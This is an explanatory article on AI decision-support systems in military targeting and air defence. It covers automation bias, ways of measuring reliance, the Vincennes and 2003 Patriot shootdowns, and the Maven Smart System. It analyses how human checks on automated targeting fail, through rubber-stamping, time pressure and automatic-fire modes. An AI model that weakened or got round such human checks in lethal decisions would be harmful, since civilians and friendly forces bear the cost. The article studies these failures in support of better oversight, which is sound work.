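# AI advisory systems in military decision-making and their effects on human judgement

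## How military advisory systems work and how reliance on them is measured

A military advisory system, called a decision-support system in the technical literature, is software that gathers data and offers information, predictions or recommendations to a human decision-maker. Armed forces use such software to sort satellite images, list possible targets, estimate the damage from a strike and plan ammunition supply. Well-known examples are the United States' Maven Smart System, Ukraine's Delta, and Israel's Gospel and Lavender. All of them leave the formal decision to a human, but their output can influence that decision. People make mistakes both by following bad advice and by rejecting good advice. Psychologists began measuring the first kind of mistake in simulated cockpits in the early 1990s, decades before the current military systems existed.

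### What the software does

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, define the current generation of these systems by function. Writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, they list six:

- Ingest: the system takes in sensor reports, imagery, intelligence, weather, supply data and even social media posts, and links them in one constantly updated store.
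- Generate: from that store it produces information for one user's job. An air defender sees which aircraft might be a threat and which units could intercept them, while a supply planner sees which units will soon run short.
- Enable: users build their own displays, reports and workflows.
- Automate: once a person has decided, the software writes and sends the necessary orders.
- Share: other authorised users receive all or part of the store, filtered by secrecy level and need.
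- Interface: the system exchanges data directly with older military software, so nobody has to retype coordinates.

Only the second of these resembles advice in the everyday sense, but all of them affect the decision. Ingestion determines what evidence is available, and sharing means that colleagues who check one another's work may all be looking at the same picture of the situation.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides the output of advisory systems into descriptions (this object is a vehicle), predictions (the column will reach the bridge by noon) and recommendations (strike this target first). It also distinguishes advisory systems from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. A false identification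 by an autonomous weapon can kill directly, whereas one by an advisory system does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. Which category a system belongs to can depend on its mode. The Patriot air-defence system, for example, has one mode in which the operator fires and another in which the system fires by itself.

### One target, from image to strike

The targeting cycle is the sequence of finding, identifying, approving, striking and assessing a target. Military doctrines divide it differently. Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result.

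Commanders set the goals first, and Blanchard and Bruun think meaningful AI support at this stage is still more hope than practice. But developers have already decided which classes of object the detection software can recognise, and the software will later leave any other object unmarked on the screen.

A satellite passes over the town, and the software marks the launcher in the image. This is where the software first shapes what a human sees, because an analyst with more imagery than anyone could view will look where the marks are and may miss a launcher without one. *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, an article from the field artillery community, reports that in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps the marks go out to the whole staff at once as a live map layer. The intelligence analyst who confirms the launcher and the artillery officer who wants to hit it therefore start from the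 same mark.

The next step is to place the launcher on a target list. Software can compare it with other data and rank it, and the rank affects how soon and how closely people examine it. Software can then help choose a weapon and estimate collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians or civilian objects. A commander who sees only the final estimate cannot tell whether the population data behind it are a week or five years old.

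The commander then approves or refuses the strike. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how Maven passes the file from the analyst to the decision-maker, then to the firing unit, and back to analysts who assess the damage. The approval is a single step near the end of this chain, and by then software may have identified the launcher, ranked it, matched it with a weapon and estimated the civilian harm. After the strike, software can also help assess the damage, and that assessment is used in drawing up the next target list.

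*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) rejects the common view that such tools are harmless because they only assist. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a study by Arthur Holland Michel for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) with the ICRC's comments, raises a related concern. When one system merges several steps that people used to take separately, the user may be left to judge only whether to trust the system, which the ICRC calls a "rubber stamp".

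The law of armed conflict places three basic duties on the people who plan and approve a strike. Distinction requires them to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Precaution requires them to take all feasible steps to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. The ICRC holds that a commander may use software to inform these judgements but cannot hand them over to it, and that relying on a single system's output would probably not satisfy the law.

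### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It produces two types of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as when the software labels a farm truck as a launcher and the commander strikes it. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, nobody looks for the civilians next to a launcher because nothing on the screen marks them.

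Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, add that an error counts as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the machine's advice. In what they call the weak form, the person never looks at that evidence. In the strong form, the person sees it and defers to the machine anyway. If the workload was so unreasonable that nobody could have checked, they do not count the error as automation bias, and on that view the fault lies with how the work was set up.

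The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, rejecting or discounting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. Jovchevski and colleagues point to research in which people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it still outperformed human judgement. Calibrated reliance lies between the two failings and means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. A high approval rate alone therefore can't show whether an officer's reliance is calibrated. An officer who accepts 95 recommendations out of 100 may be careless, or may have correctly spotted the five bad ones.

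*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) is the classic laboratory demonstration of automation bias. In the experiment, 80 students used a basic flight simulator. Each student kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button on passing certain points on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told everyone that the instruments were always accurate, and warned the aided group that the aid was not. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and on another six it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted.

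Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed about 65% of the aid's false instructions.

Skitka and colleagues concluded that the students without the aid did better, but that holds only for the events on which the aid failed. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on the research for NASA, reports the full scores. Over all 100 events, the aided students averaged 88.67 correct responses and the others 83.68. The aided students averaged about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the other twelve. A buyer looking at the total would have kept the aid. Whether that would be wise depends on what the twelve events are, since in targeting a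 single error could mean striking a school.

Skitka and her colleagues put more weight on saved effort than on excessive faith in computers. In their view, people relied on the aid's prompt, or its silence, instead of checking the gauges. Excessive faith does not explain the errors well, because the aided students on average underestimated the aid, believing that it alerted them to about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both types.

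These were students in a simple simulator, but professionals have done no better in some tests. Aviation Today describes trials in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, though they said afterwards that such a warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a follow-up study, Skitka found that 48 pairs of students made no fewer errors than 48 students working alone. Ordering people to verify the aid's instructions made no clear difference either. Teaching them about the two types of error cut errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change errors of omission.

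### First answer, advice, final answer

The 1999 experiment compared two groups of people. In another design, now a standard one, each person gives a first answer, sees the machine's advice, and then gives a final answer. Without the first answer, as *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out, researchers cannot tell whether a person followed correct advice or already had the same idea. If the final answer is wrong, they also cannot tell whether the advice misled the person or the person was wrong from the start.

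Reliance can be observed only where a person's first answer differs from the advice. Suppose that in a two-way choice, such as "military vehicle or civilian vehicle", a human working alone is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a machine in 90. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the machine is no more likely to be wrong in cases the human gets wrong than in any others. Multiplying the rates then gives the sizes of four groups of cases, defined by whether the human and the machine are each right or wrong.

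| Human's first answer | Machine's advice | Cases in 100 | Human keeps the first answer | Human switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 | Right | No disagreement |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | Right (correct self-reliance) | Wrong (over-reliance) |
| Wrong | Right | 18 | Wrong (under-reliance) | Right (correct reliance on the machine) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Wrong | No disagreement |

Suppose that in 100 cases, the human and the machine are both right in 72, only the human is right in 8, only the machine is right in 18, and both give the same wrong answer in 2. A human who never follows the machine scores 72 + 8 = 80, one who always follows it scores 72 + 18 = 90, and one who chooses correctly whenever the two disagree scores 72 + 8 + 18 = 98. Even that human misses the 2 cases where both are wrong, because nothing signals a problem when the answers match.

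The final score depends on how the person handles the 26 disagreements. Researchers often summarise this in two rates: how often the person switches to the system's answer in the 18 cases where it is right, and how often they keep their own answer in the 8 where theirs is right. To match the score from always following the system, the person has to pick the right answer in 18 of the 26, or 69%. Settling each disagreement by coin toss would give an average total of 85, five points lower than always following the system.

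The 98 is a generous ceiling. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a different benchmark, the score from making the best possible use of the information in the human's and the machine's predictions. If only their two bare answers are available, that score is 90, because when they disagree, the odds favour the machine by 18 to 8. Scoring above 90 requires more information, such as a second sensor, a phone call to a nearby unit, or a well-founded sense of which cases the machine gets wrong.

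Published error rates need careful interpretation because researchers count errors differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares three schemes. An older scheme counts a case as over-reliance when the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong. A newer one excludes such cases because the first answer already agreed with the advice, so nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. The three-step test also presents advice in every case, so it is of little use for measuring errors of omission, which arise because no advice came.

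### How human-machine pairs perform

In the example, the human and the AI together can beat either one alone, but only if the human is good at choosing between their own answer and the AI's. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) checked how often that happens by pooling 370 comparisons from 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. They report results in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

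Human-machine pairs did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The loss was clear in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). The result depended most on whether the human or the machine was better alone. Pairs outperformed both when the human was better (g = 0.46) but fell short of the machine when the machine was better (g = −0.54).

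In one of these experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the machine's advice, while the machine alone was right 73% of the time. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the machine 73%, and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The arithmetic is consistent with this. Swapping the 80 and the 90 in the example makes the human the stronger partner, but the person still has to settle 18 of the 26 disagreements correctly to match the better of the two. Since that requirement is the same in both directions, the difference must come from how people choose. A habit of sticking with one's own answer would also produce the difference, because it does little harm when that answer is usually the better one.

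A later synthesis covers generative AI, which produces text and images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Human-AI pairs again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35), though the second figure rests on only 171 comparisons. Explanations of the AI's advice made no measurable difference in the 2024 synthesis. In the 2026 synthesis, they were associated with larger gains over humans working alone, but the researchers call that analysis exploratory. AI agents searched for the 2026 papers, read them and extracted the data, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage.

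Results varied widely between experiments in both syntheses, and the participants included students, doctors and paid online workers, so neither average predicts how a trained targeting staff would perform. The comparison itself still applies to military systems. Showing that a commander decides better with software than without it does not show whether the commander's involvement made the decision better or worse than the software's own.

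### Time, shared data and hidden reasoning

The person in the example formed their own answer first, made errors independent of the system's, and had time to think about each disagreement. A person working on targeting may have none of these advantages.

Speed is a main reason for buying these systems. Holland Michel cites estimates that they could cut some tasks from hours to minutes and others from minutes to seconds. Suppose the person in the example has time to examine only ten of the 26 disagreements properly, gets all ten right, and follows the machine on the rest. The score drops from 98 to about 93. If there is no time to examine any of them, the score is 90, the same as the machine's alone. The ICRC notes that slowing down to allow what soldiers call "tactical patience" is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

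Human and machine errors may not be independent when both judgements rest on the same data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes this point about research, but it applies equally to a staff and its software reading the same satellite feed. In the extreme case, all ten of the machine's errors fall among the human's twenty. The two then disagree in only ten cases, the machine is right in every one, and the best possible score falls from 98 to 90. Agreement also becomes less reassuring, because an answer that both give is right 97% of the time with independent errors but 89% with fully overlapping ones. In medicine, by contrast, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups of doctors and AI models beat either kind alone because people and machines made different mistakes, which cancelled out.

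Reliance is harder to measure in targeting than in the laboratory. The three-step test is designed so that the person answers before seeing any advice. An analyst who opens an image with the launcher already marked has no first answer to compare with the machine's, and neither the analyst nor a later investigator can say what that answer would have been.

When a system's reasoning is hidden, it is hard to tell the 8 disagreements from the 18. Older advisory software followed rules written by programmers, so the same input always gave the same output and a user could trace why. Machine learning systems derive their rules from examples. The ICRC gives the hypothetical case of a system that reports 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and advises an artillery strike. The figure does not show the officer which features of the vehicle produced it, or whether the training examples included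 similar villages in the same season.

That last doubt also applies to the machine's accuracy figure of 90, because accuracy measured under test conditions can fall when conditions change. Probasco reports that soldiers using Maven noticed its detection software getting worse as the weather shifted, and had the developers improve it. If the accuracy in the example had fallen from 90 to 70 without anyone noticing, the person who always follows the machine would score 70, ten points worse than the person who never does.

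## Air-defence crews and machine advice: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Air-defence crews had to judge machine advice in very little time long before current targeting software existed. Official inquiries have reconstructed two of their worst mistakes. On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a CSET study, treats the Patriot shootdowns as automation bias and the Vincennes shootdown as bias against the machine. The inquiries support the label for Patriot better than the one for the Vincennes, but neither fits completely.

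### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines a long-range radar with computers that track many aircraft at once and guide missiles to them. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered. In the operations room, four large screens showed the captain and his senior officers each aircraft's position, course and speed, and any label an operator had typed. The screens could not show altitude in real time, so an officer had to read it from a smaller text display at his own console.

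The crew also had signals from aircraft transponders, radio devices that answer an electronic query with a code. Civilian airliners answer in what the Navy calls Mode III, which military aircraft can use too. Only military aircraft use Mode II, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14 fighters were sending Mode II code 1100. Flight 655 sent Mode III code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit.

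The table follows the flight in local time, with distances in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported | What the captain did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | New aircraft 47 miles away, Mode III code 6760 | An operator marks it "unknown, assumed enemy" | Directs a gun battle with Iranian boats |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, Mode III only | A supervisor reports Mode II and a possible F-14; an operator types "F-14" on the large screen | Continues the gun battle |
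| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air-warfare officer reports an F-14 to headquarters; another officer calls out that it may be an airliner | Plans to fire at 20 miles; raises a hand to acknowledge the airliner warning |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, climbing | Some operators later recall a descent beginning here | Holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, climbing | A coordinator starts calling out a falling altitude | Decides to fire near the end of the minute |
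| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, climbing | Reports of a descent continue | Turns the firing key |

The identification supervisor selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian airlines shared with the Iranian air force. The selection symbol moved with the aircraft, but the zone from which a separate indicator collected transponder replies stayed over the airport for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that the false Mode II report came from another aircraft's reply, possibly from a military plane on the ground, since atmospheric conditions that day were carrying radio signals unusually far. The tactical information coordinator, whose job included passing data to the senior officers, repeated the query and got only Mode III, but the F-14 label stayed on the screen.

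The same coordinator then called out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is convinced that an attack is coming unconsciously distorts new data to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought the coordinator may have read out only the distance, which was shrinking, and his listeners may have mistaken it for altitude, or he may have confused the two figures himself. Crew members' later recollections were unreliable. One firmly recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the tapes showed the airliner at that altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell.

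The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, the year before. Of the 150 aircraft that US ships in the region had challenged by radio in the previous month, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. The supervisor checked the airline schedule, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. Its pilot never answered the ship's warnings. He was probably not listening to the distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

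Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. During that time one of his guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment across the operations room. He relied on his air-warfare officer, who could have seen the aircraft's true altitude on the console in front of him but passed on the coordinator's reports without checking them. The officer told US Department of Defense investigators that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

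Senior commanders disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The captain of the Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, judged the aircraft to be no threat, partly because it would pass far from his own ship. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had at first repeated the crew's errors in public, announcing that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor.

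### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Aegis measured the airliner's altitude correctly and recorded the right transponder code. One operator marked the aircraft as an assumed enemy, and another labelled it an F-14. Crowe wrote in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense investigation that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that this was still a matter for human judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. However, the investigation records no display that read "civilian airliner", so the crew had no such advice to reject.

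The 2026 article seems to state the claim more strongly than the 2024 CSET study it cites. In that study, Kahn and colleagues also credit Aegis with identifying a civilian aircraft, but say only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information.

The correct data would have suggested an airliner but not proved it, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes flew along airline routes and sent Mode III codes. Fogarty still thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. In that sense the crew relied on the machine too little. But "algorithm aversion" describes this poorly, because the air-warfare officer said he reacted to his colleagues and did not weigh the altitude reading. The tapes could not show what he or the captain had called up on their consoles. The F-14 identification, moreover, came from giving too much weight to one machine signal.

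### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot, the US Army's land-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, needs a person to authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode but not in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system built to counter a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where the air was more crowded and mistakes were more likely. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had warned the Army in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode, and later led the Army's study of what went wrong with Patriot's operators in 2003.

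The first shootdown came just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, as a Royal Air Force Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) attributes this partly to very broad classification rules, which the programmers had based on missiles from around the world rather than on the known threat from Iraq. The battery queried the Tornado's transponder but got no reply because the transponder had failed, most likely from a power fault that triggered no cockpit warning.

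The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio relay through another battery, and they lacked the codes for a second type of transponder check. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator, whom the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

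Patriot's operating mode in this case is unclear from public accounts. The British summary describes the crew as deciding to fire but does not name a mode. In the CSET study, Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes Patriot's operation during the war as largely automatic.

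The second shootdown followed an attempt to add a human check. Hawley reports that after the loss of the Tornado, units left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires, and the first available launcher fired an interceptor. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18. The Register (2004) identifies the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and died instantly.

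An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and argues that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* also describes a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked a US fighter and the fighter responded by bombing a radar.

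Firing on the Tornado was an error of commission, but it may not count as automation bias by the test Jovchevski and colleagues propose, because the crew had little chance to check the classification with only a minute, a poor radio link and missing codes. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director did trust a false track, but the launch came from an order that had an effect he did not intend.

### Aegis and Patriot doctrine

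The CSET study finds that the two systems offer nearly the same choices about how much to automate.

| Who does what | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies the aircraft or missile | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Software identifies it | Identification rules that the crew switches on | Automatic identification mode |
| Software picks out threats and a person fires | "Auto SM" | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
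| Software fires unless a person stops it | "Auto-Special" | Automatic engagement mode |

The Army and Navy used these options differently. Kahn and colleagues report that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and that critics described the training as rote drills. Patriot's perceived success in the 1991 Gulf War had added to crews' confidence. The Navy preferred to leave decisions to people. Even when Aegis is in an automatic mode, several sailors work to identify each aircraft, and a 1991 training manual included a warning that the transponder equipment might be faulty.

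That manual was published three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it is not proof of what the ship's crew had learned. Distrust of a machine also does not make a crew slower to shoot. Under the same manual, sailors must assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they do not receive the correct transponder reply. In both the Vincennes and Tornado cases, the lack of a reply counted against the aircraft, though the airliner's pilot was probably not listening and the Tornado's transponder was broken.

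The accidents differ mainly in where the wrong information came from. On the Vincennes, Aegis had the correct altitude, but the large screens did not show it, and stress and expectation distorted what the crew told one another. In the Patriot cases, the software itself was wrong, and doctrine and training encouraged crews to trust it. More trust in the system's data might have saved Flight 655, but it would not have helped the Tornado.

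*Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces military accidents like these to the way armed forces buy and develop software. It describes a 1991 Patriot failure in which the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted that soldiers would run the computer for so long without restarting it. Several details of the 1988 and 2003 accidents fit this account, including the transponder zone that stayed over Bandar Abbas and Patriot's broad rules for recognising missiles. But design was only part of the problem. The British board's eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado included crew training, the battery's isolation and the planning of aircraft routes.

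### Changes after the accidents

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Department of Defense investigation recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the transponder zone follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to separate crucial information from the rest and to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty proposed training exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners among simulated attackers. He also recommended that the ship's air-warfare officer stop doubling as a radio operator. These proposals were made within weeks of the shootdown and do not show what the Navy later installed or taught. Commanders also turned some down. Fogarty's rewritten radio warning would have quoted an aircraft's transponder code so that its pilot could recognise the call, but Crist rejected it because he considered a version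 already in use adequate.

After Patriot shot down the F/A-18 during the war, Hawley writes, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. He notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to ask first. The restriction went untested because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. The Defense Science Board later called for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to the transponder system and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that it was carrying out its own recommendations, which included a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

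According to Hawley, by 2017 the Army had added oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and begun teaching operators how to question the system's classifications. He thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that Patriot can be wrong. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became expert. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

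### How often such errors occur

The two Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft can look very rare or very common, depending on whether they are compared with all coalition flights or with Patriot engagements. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of war. That makes one shootdown for every 20,500 flights, which approximates the risk to a pilot on one flight. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements, of which two (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

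The number of real threats also affects how far a crew should trust an alarm. Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending. If the software had detected all nine but also misclassified one in every 1,000 friendly flights as a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms, and 18% of all alarms would have been correct. With 900 missiles, all detected, and the same 41 false alarms, 96% would have been correct. This is why the board could consider a largely automatic procedure necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to Iraq in 2003.

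Measuring how well crews judge advice would also require data on cases that ended well, including false alarms they rejected and correct warnings they followed. Inquiries into fatal accidents do not collect these data. Hawley mentions near misses with Patriot in 1991, but only from anecdotal reports. The 150 radio challenges in the month before the Vincennes shootdown show that crews often had to assess unknown aircraft, but not how often they misread their displays without consequence. One shootdown by an Aegis ship and two by Patriot batteries 15 years later cannot show whether Navy or Army doctrine leads to fewer errors, because the crews also differed in their equipment, expected threats and surrounding traffic.

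## The Maven Smart System and the growth of spending

Aegis and Patriot help a single crew defend against aircraft and missiles, while officers use the Maven Smart System to search imagery, follow friendly and enemy forces, choose weapons and send orders. The US Department of Defense has expanded it from a trial with one Army corps in 2020 to more than 100,000 users in 2026. Officials have said a good deal about its users, speed and budget, but very little about whether people make better decisions with it.

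### From drone video to artillery

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and covers several kinds of AI work, including software that recognises objects in images. The Maven Smart System, usually shortened to Maven, is the platform on which staff see and use the results. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), links the programme to a shortage of analysts. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded so much video that some of it went unwatched. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then became the main industrial partner.

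The programme's founding director, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, wanted to connect intelligence work more closely to operations. According to Probasco, Cukor found willing partners in the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army force that deploys at short notice. The change of direction diverted money that the intelligence community had planned to use for its own analysis.

The corps' first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. But Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps' work on AI for artillery, said it showed "the art of the possible". The corps then ran a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. John Cogbill, a general in the corps, said in a speech covered by MeriTalk (2024) that the initial aim was just to find possible targets with software and pass them digitally to a unit that could shoot. Teams started in simulations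 and worked up to firing live rounds at practice targets.

Developers sat beside the soldiers and revised the software in 90-day cycles. At least 21 companies took part, and the programme sometimes gave several of them the same task to see whose product worked best. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged progress by how efficiently his staff processed targets rather than by whether the developers met a fixed software plan. This let the developers drop ideas that failed, and it also made efficiency the main measure of success from the start.

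The Maven programme also had early uses beyond targeting. AFCEA's *Afghanistan Evacuation Data Affects JADC2 Future* lists it among five data platforms that helped the Joint Staff follow the 2021 airlift of 124,000 people from Kabul.

In 2022 the Pentagon split most of the programme between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over image recognition, and the Chief Digital and AI Office, which paid for the platform's licences. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, reported an official's complaint that Congress was delaying the move. Maven still had no guaranteed long-term budget in 2024. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make it a "programme of record", a formally approved purchase with its own place in the budget, and to put the platform under the Chief Digital and AI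 Office.

### What a Maven user sees and does

The main screen is a map that combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. CSIS reports that the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Recognition software searches the imagery and puts a yellow box around anything it classes as a possible target, and an analyst can confirm or correct the label.

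In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a marked object and asks what could strike it. Maven ranks the aircraft and other weapons nearby, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. After choosing one, the user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

Staff used to do this work across several programs. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people had been moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that in September he gave the number as "six, eight, ten". Cukor has said that before such software, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and had 3% left for analysis.

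Combining the steps removes some errors but may hide others. A person who retypes coordinates from one system into another can mistype them, but can also notice that they point to the wrong side of a river. The demonstrated comparison of time, distance and fuel shows which weapon can arrive first, but leaves out other important considerations, such as which would cause the least harm to civilians. CSIS says Maven brings information about civilian populations into the same interface, so a user can look for it, but a ranking based on those three factors would not take it into account.

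Maven also includes tools built on large language models, AI models that answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language. Palantir's documents describe assistants that analyse uploaded files and one that searches the rules on sharing secrets with allies. These tools ran on Anthropic's Claude until at least early 2026. That year Anthropic refused to accept "any lawful use" of Claude, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges military suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. A new model may make different mistakes, so what users have learned about when to distrust the assistant may not apply to it.

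Some evidence suggests that Maven's users do not simply accept what it shows them. Probasco reports that operators switched off recognition algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling. That is what calibrated reliance should look like, but the account comes from interviews and does not show how often accuracy fell without anyone noticing.

### The spread of Maven

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in May 2025 that Maven had more than 20,000 active users, over twice as many as in January. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, later said that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (quoted in Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol linked the later growth to the war with Iran.

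Palantir claims that the number of users has doubled every six months. At that rate, Whitworth's 20,000 would grow to about 50,000 in January 2026, which matches Mazol's figure, and to about 127,000 in September, which is consistent with "over 100,000", though that figure is too imprecise to confirm it. These totals do not show what people use the system for, and someone who checks a map once a week may count the same as someone who selects targets all day.

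By early 2026, every US combatant command had Maven licences. These commands are the headquarters that run operations in a region or manage a function such as transport. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that all of them were using Maven.

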